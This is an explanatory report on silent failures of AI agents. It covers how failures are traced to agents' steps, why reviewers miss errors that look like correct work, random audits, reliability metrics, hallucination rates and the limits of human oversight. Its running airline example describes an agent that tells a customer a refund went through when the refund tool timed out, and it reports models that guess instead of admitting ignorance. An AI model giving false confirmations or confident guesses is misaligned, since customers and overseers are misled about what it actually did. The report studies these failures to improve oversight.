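| Chen and colleagues | Step 9, where the agent responsible for catching the error missed it |
| Shah | Both steps, with a share of the responsibility each |

Shah's method divides the blame using the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one increases the chance of failure. The airline's overpayment required both mistakes, so whichever is added second gets all the blame in that order. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets half the blame. In a test on an artificial system with two such steps and one harmless one, Shah's program assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and roughly 0. This confirms that the calculation works, but not that it is practical for long runs of real agents, where each combination of steps must be replayed many times.

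Human experts disagree about causes too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. One might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The paper concludes that looking for a single true cause is a mistake. It ranks steps by how many experts chose them, so that developers can begin with the ones all the experts consider wrong.

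Other studies found more agreement. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), at least two of three annotators agreed on 98.2% of customer-service failures and 91.9% of coding failures. This standard is easier to meet because the third annotator can disagree every time, but chance would still produce far less agreement in runs that average 29 and 120 steps. Disagreement probably depends a lot on the task, since a refund policy specifies what the agent should have done, while an open-ended research question allows several good strategies.

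Sometimes none of the agent's steps caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs for this reason. A judge that must always name a step will get every such case wrong.

### Sorting failures by type

Developers can also identify the kind of failure without locating the exact step. Cemri and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of failures from more than 1,600 traces of multi-agent systems in seven frameworks. According to Wu's summary, it has 14 types of failure in three categories: poor specification of the system or task, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. Annotators agreed closely on the types, with a score of 0.88 on a scale similar to the one above.

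The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different data and measures, but it makes sense that people agree more easily on the type of failure than on the step that caused it. The type is often enough to suggest a repair. If most of the airline's overpayments involve poor checking, the airline should improve the checking agent, even if nobody can settle whether step 4 or step 9 was the cause. However, the taxonomy describes failures visible in a trace, so it helps less with a job that never ran.

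### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Engineers who understand exactly what happened still have to choose what to fix. For each silent failure in the personal assistant, Wu's postmortems separate the event that started it (the trigger), the design flaw that spread it (the amplifier) and whatever kept anyone from noticing (the concealer). The airline's agent would also fail silently if the refund tool timed out and the agent told the customer that the refund had gone through.

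| Part | In this example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The refund tool times out | Make the tool faster |
| Amplifier | The harness passes the empty result to the model as if it were data | Return an explicit error |
| Concealer | The dashboard counts only failed web requests | Compare confirmations with the refunds table |

Engineers tend to fix the trigger first because it is the most obvious part. But a faster refund tool won't help with the next network fault, and countless other events could start the same chain. The system has far fewer amplifiers and concealers than possible triggers, and its owners control them. In one of Wu's incidents, a model left out a line of its output, and a program that identified fields by position put every later field in the wrong place. Asking the model not to skip lines might have helped for a while, but identifying the fields by name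 fixes the problem whichever line goes missing.

Wu reports that every failure that recurred had followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, a missing line of code was fixed in a single script, but two days later the same omission was found in eight others because an automatic tool had copied the mistake. When Wu wrote a program to search the whole code base for a type of flaw, that type had not recurred by the end of the study. Like Wu's other findings, this comes from a single system and needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

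Broader repairs can cause new failures. Wu added a shared function to retry failed operations, but the way it passed on error codes silently stopped 20 scripts partway through.

The failed backup that went unnoticed for 60 days shows how long the search for a cause can take. Wu rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection, before finding the security rule responsible in the operating system's log. Each time the data ruled out an explanation, Wu added another diagnostic measurement instead of changing code on a guess. Another of Wu's repairs fixed a real problem with file ownership, but that problem was unrelated to the permission error Wu meant to fix. Wu discovered this only by checking afterwards and seeing the same error.

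## What would justify trusting a system whose errors look like its correct work?

An airline that has repaired every fault it knows about still has to decide how far to rely on its agent. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways to get this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation for a job it can't do, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have done the job well. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

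People normally judge how much to trust a system by the errors they see. If a navigation app sends a driver down a closed road, the driver trusts it a little less. When errors look like correct work, users see only some of them and overestimate the system's reliability. If an agent gets 6% of its financial briefs wrong and readers notice a quarter of the errors, they will think it fails 1.5% of the time.

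This also affects how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a full check is worth the effort. If the check costs $c$ and an error that gets through costs $L$, checking pays when the error rate is above $c/L$. In its example, a brief has nine lines that take three minutes each to check, and an error costs ten hours, so the threshold is

$$\frac{9 \times 3}{600} = 4.5\%$$

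Readers who believe the error rate is 1.5% will sensibly stop checking. But at the true rate of 6%, errors waste an average of 36 minutes per unchecked brief, while a full check would take only 27. Once readers stop checking, they also lose their best chance of discovering that the error rate is higher than they believed.

Long runs of success make this worse. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises decades of research on people who monitor machines. They detect a smaller share of problems as problems become rarer and as they spend longer watching, and they check a system less as its failure rate falls. Checking less is reasonable if the system has improved, but the user's experience is much the same if the errors have only become harder to see.

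### What people catch when the output reads well

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier study of 12 users, people accepted plausible outputs without evaluating them thoroughly and recognised the lapse only afterwards.

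Experts who check a system's output can still miss many of its errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

Better displays don't necessarily fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the traces of an agent that operates a computer. The final interface listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. By Lee and See's standard, this made their calibration worse.

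The most common remedy is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Citing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked promising, but there is little evidence on them so far.

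A warning may not protect the company either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying mainly on conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks. In real work, people may check more carefully when their own money or job is at stake, or less carefully on the hundredth routine task of the week.

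### What developers say they trust

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* asked developers how far they trust the output of AI tools in their work, and 14,304 answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
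| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust to get 87% for 2026, and compares this with 31% for 2025. Trust probably didn't rise by 56 points, because the 2025 figures were about trust in the accuracy of AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. A developer who distrusts the accuracy of AI code but uses it for low-risk tasks could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as trusting in 2026.

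Nearly half of these developers trust AI only where they can easily verify it. Their habits are consistent with this. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to generate code in areas they know, and 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. This looks like well-calibrated trust, provided developers can tell which outputs they have verified. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often thought they had verified outputs when they had not.

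### What 300 clean runs can establish

A random audit measures reliability without waiting for errors to become visible. The airline picks runs at random from all its conversations, including those that drew no complaint and no flag, and a reviewer decides whether each one succeeded. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 runs and a failure rate of 1%, this is

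$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If the reviewer finds no failures in 300 runs, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure slightly less than one time in 20. The usual shortcut for this limit is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs. If the reviewer finds one failure, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

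This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer catches only a share $c$ of them, the audit measures $cp$ instead of $p$, and the limit becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{c\,n}$$

A reviewer who misses half the failures therefore doubles the limit to about 2%. At the 44% catch rate in *EduPanel*, the limit would be about 2.3%. The table shows how many clean runs the airline needs for stricter limits.

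| Limit on the failure rate | Runs, if the reviewer catches every failure | Runs, if the reviewer misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Even the 1% limit allows up to 500 failures in 50,000 weekly conversations. Some industries need far greater reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. It would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe to show, from error counts alone, that a system meets this target.

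The airline can estimate the catch rate by adding known failures to the sample, much as Wu broke a rule to test each check. If the reviewer catches 10 of 20, the best estimate is 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, which would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 3.3%. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If the reviewer doesn't check the refunds table, 300 clean transcripts put no limit on the rate of false refund confirmations.

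An overall limit can also hide a high failure rate on a rare task. If 2% of the airline's conversations concern refunds to expired cards, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If all six are handled correctly, the airline can conclude only that the failure rate on that task is below about 39%. An airline that worries about expired cards should sample those conversations separately.

Finally, the airline has to repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or what customers ask changes. A company that changes its agent weekly would need to audit a new sample of 300 every week, which is a good reason to change it less often.

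### Two agents with the same average

An audit gives one average, but two agents with the same average can deserve very different treatment. Rabanser and colleagues borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car safety to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They run each task several times and calculate the share of successes $s_t$ on each of $T$ tasks. Outcome consistency is then

$$C = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\,(1 - s_t)$$

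Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two, so its consistency is 1. The second solves every task four times out of five, so its consistency is 0.36. Both succeed 80% of the time. The airline could have its staff handle the two tasks the first agent fails and rely on the agent for the rest, but the second agent could fail on any task.

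Consistency doesn't always help with silent failures, though. Two runs of the second agent disagree about 32% of the time, and when they do, the airline can tell that something is wrong. The first agent repeats its mistakes exactly, so rerunning it would never reveal them.

They measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions, by its accuracy before. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. For predictability, they ask the agent how confident it is after each task. Calibration measures whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that says "80%" after every task and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone choose which runs to check.

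Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Most models handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but many still had trouble when someone reworded the instructions. Outcome consistency stayed low. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

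Discrimination, or how well a system's doubtful outputs stand out from the rest, matters most for silent failures because people can use it to decide which outputs to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A difference in discrimination, which average accuracy would not reveal, could explain this gap.

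These measures have limits. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its overall score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally, though others might weight them differently. The score excludes safety so that many harmless runs can't hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that systems with memory or real-world effects also need measures of how well people can control them and recover from their errors.

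### Why a stronger model can give fewer warnings

The clearest warning a model can give is "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), tests models on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics, measuring both how well they recall facts and whether they decline to answer when they can't. Their company, Artificial Analysis, also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly.

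The leading models differ widely on this. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

Suppose one model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and guesses at Carbon's rate, and a more knowledgeable one knows 800 and guesses at Astra's. (The 600 and 800 are invented.)

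| | Less knowledgeable model | More knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 44 | 118 |
| "I don't know" | 356 | 82 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 6.8% | 12.9% |

The second model is more useful by most standards, since it answers 200 more questions correctly. But a user who believes every answer will be wrong nearly three times as often and will see far fewer signs that the model has limits.

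More capable models don't have to guess more. Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis' general index when it came out, and it still guessed far less than Opus 5.5. Models that know little can also have low guess rates. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 8%. Guessing seems to depend heavily on how developers train and configure a model, so buyers need to check it separately from the model's general ranking. The test measures recall of facts, though, and an agent that can look up a booking has less need to guess.

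### How teams check agents, and what NIST found

Most companies that run agents rely on people to catch the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human judgement for evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Short runs are sensible because a reviewer can follow ten steps more easily than a hundred.

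Manual review is harder to sustain as the volume of changes grows. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that developers now use agents widely to write and test code, but manual checks still decide what reaches production. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams describe pressure on reviews and worry about reliability. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read will probably catch a smaller share of the faults.

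Companies have few official instructions to follow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The false refund is a failure of functionality, but the airline's dashboards mostly cover operations.

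The NIST report documents problems and open questions instead of setting requirements. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are scattered across many machines, and teams struggle to set a baseline or decide how large a deviation should trigger a review. Automated feedback requests tend to draw replies only from unhappy users, so they are likely to miss the customer who is content with a false confirmation.

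Companies also have little incentive to tell each other about incidents, so an airline may have to discover for itself a fault that another airline found months ago.

### Five grounds for trust

Companies that sell or run AI systems offer several kinds of evidence that people should trust them.

| Ground for trust | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release with rollback | How many people a bad version can reach before it goes to everyone | Whether anyone will notice that it is bad |
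| Independent verification of outcomes | That a particular result is right | Results with no record to compare |
| Disclosure of changes | When to repeat an audit | Whether the change did harm |
| Published postmortems | How the company found and handled past faults | Faults nobody has found |
| Confidence statements | Which outputs to check first | Errors made with high confidence |

Independent verification is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on how the output reads. A bank record shows whether a refund arrived, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof no matter how persuasive the text is. The other four mostly help someone decide when and where to verify.

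A staged release is much more valuable with an audit. Suppose the airline routes 1% of its 50,000 weekly conversations to a new version that fails 2% of the time. The failures would affect about 10 customers in the first week, instead of about 1,000 under a full release. If a reviewer who catches half of all failures reads 300 of those 500 conversations, the chance of finding at least one failure is about 95%. Without the audit, the airline would see no errors and release the version to everyone. A rollback restores only the old program, so the airline would still have to find the customers who never got their money.

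Disclosure is most useful when the company dates its changes and explains them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% at launch and 2% a few hours later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well be true, but a customer who read the page before the change would have had no reason to check it again.

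Postmortems are better evidence about the company than about the system. Anthropic's two reports give customers good reason to think the company investigates complaints and eventually explains them. But the six published faults don't show how many others went unnoticed, and a company that publishes nothing may have had fewer faults or looked less hard for them.

An agent's statements of confidence are the easiest evidence to get, but they are useful only if the agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An airline could test this by comparing the agent's stated confidence on audited runs that succeeded with its stated confidence on audited runs that failed. If the two sets look alike, the airline should ignore the statements.

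### Is ordinary engineering enough?

There is a good case that trusting these systems requires nothing new. Ordinary code and settings caused most of the failures in Claude and in Wu's assistant, and the repairs were familiar. Companies also rely on employees whose mistakes can look like correct work, and they manage this risk with audits, spending limits and second signatures.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend much the same approach. A company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial, and investigate incidents the way airlines do. The more independently an agent works, the more reliable it would need to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if it worked unsupervised.

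*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues instead that people need to supervise agents while they work. Developers build agents for tasks nobody has spelled out, so nobody can list everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. The paper adds that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most companies can afford, and that reviewing finished outputs misses too many errors. However, live supervision also needs evidence that it works, because it depends on the same human attention that failed to catch the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

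The disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can recognise a failure with less effort than redoing the work. The airline can check refunds with a database query, so it can measure its failure rate as precisely as it likes. Reviewers checking a summary of a new regulation can't tell what share of the real errors they catch, so they can't infer an upper limit on the failure rate even from an audit that finds no errors.

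Citations help with part of this, because a reviewer can follow each one and check the claim. But a rule that the summary leaves out has no citation to follow. To find omissions, someone has to read the regulation without relying on the summary, which uses up the time the assistant saved. A law firm could do this for one summary in 20 and keep most of the time savings. But if it produces ten summaries a week, auditing 300 at that rate will take more than 11 years, and the firm will have replaced the model many times by then.
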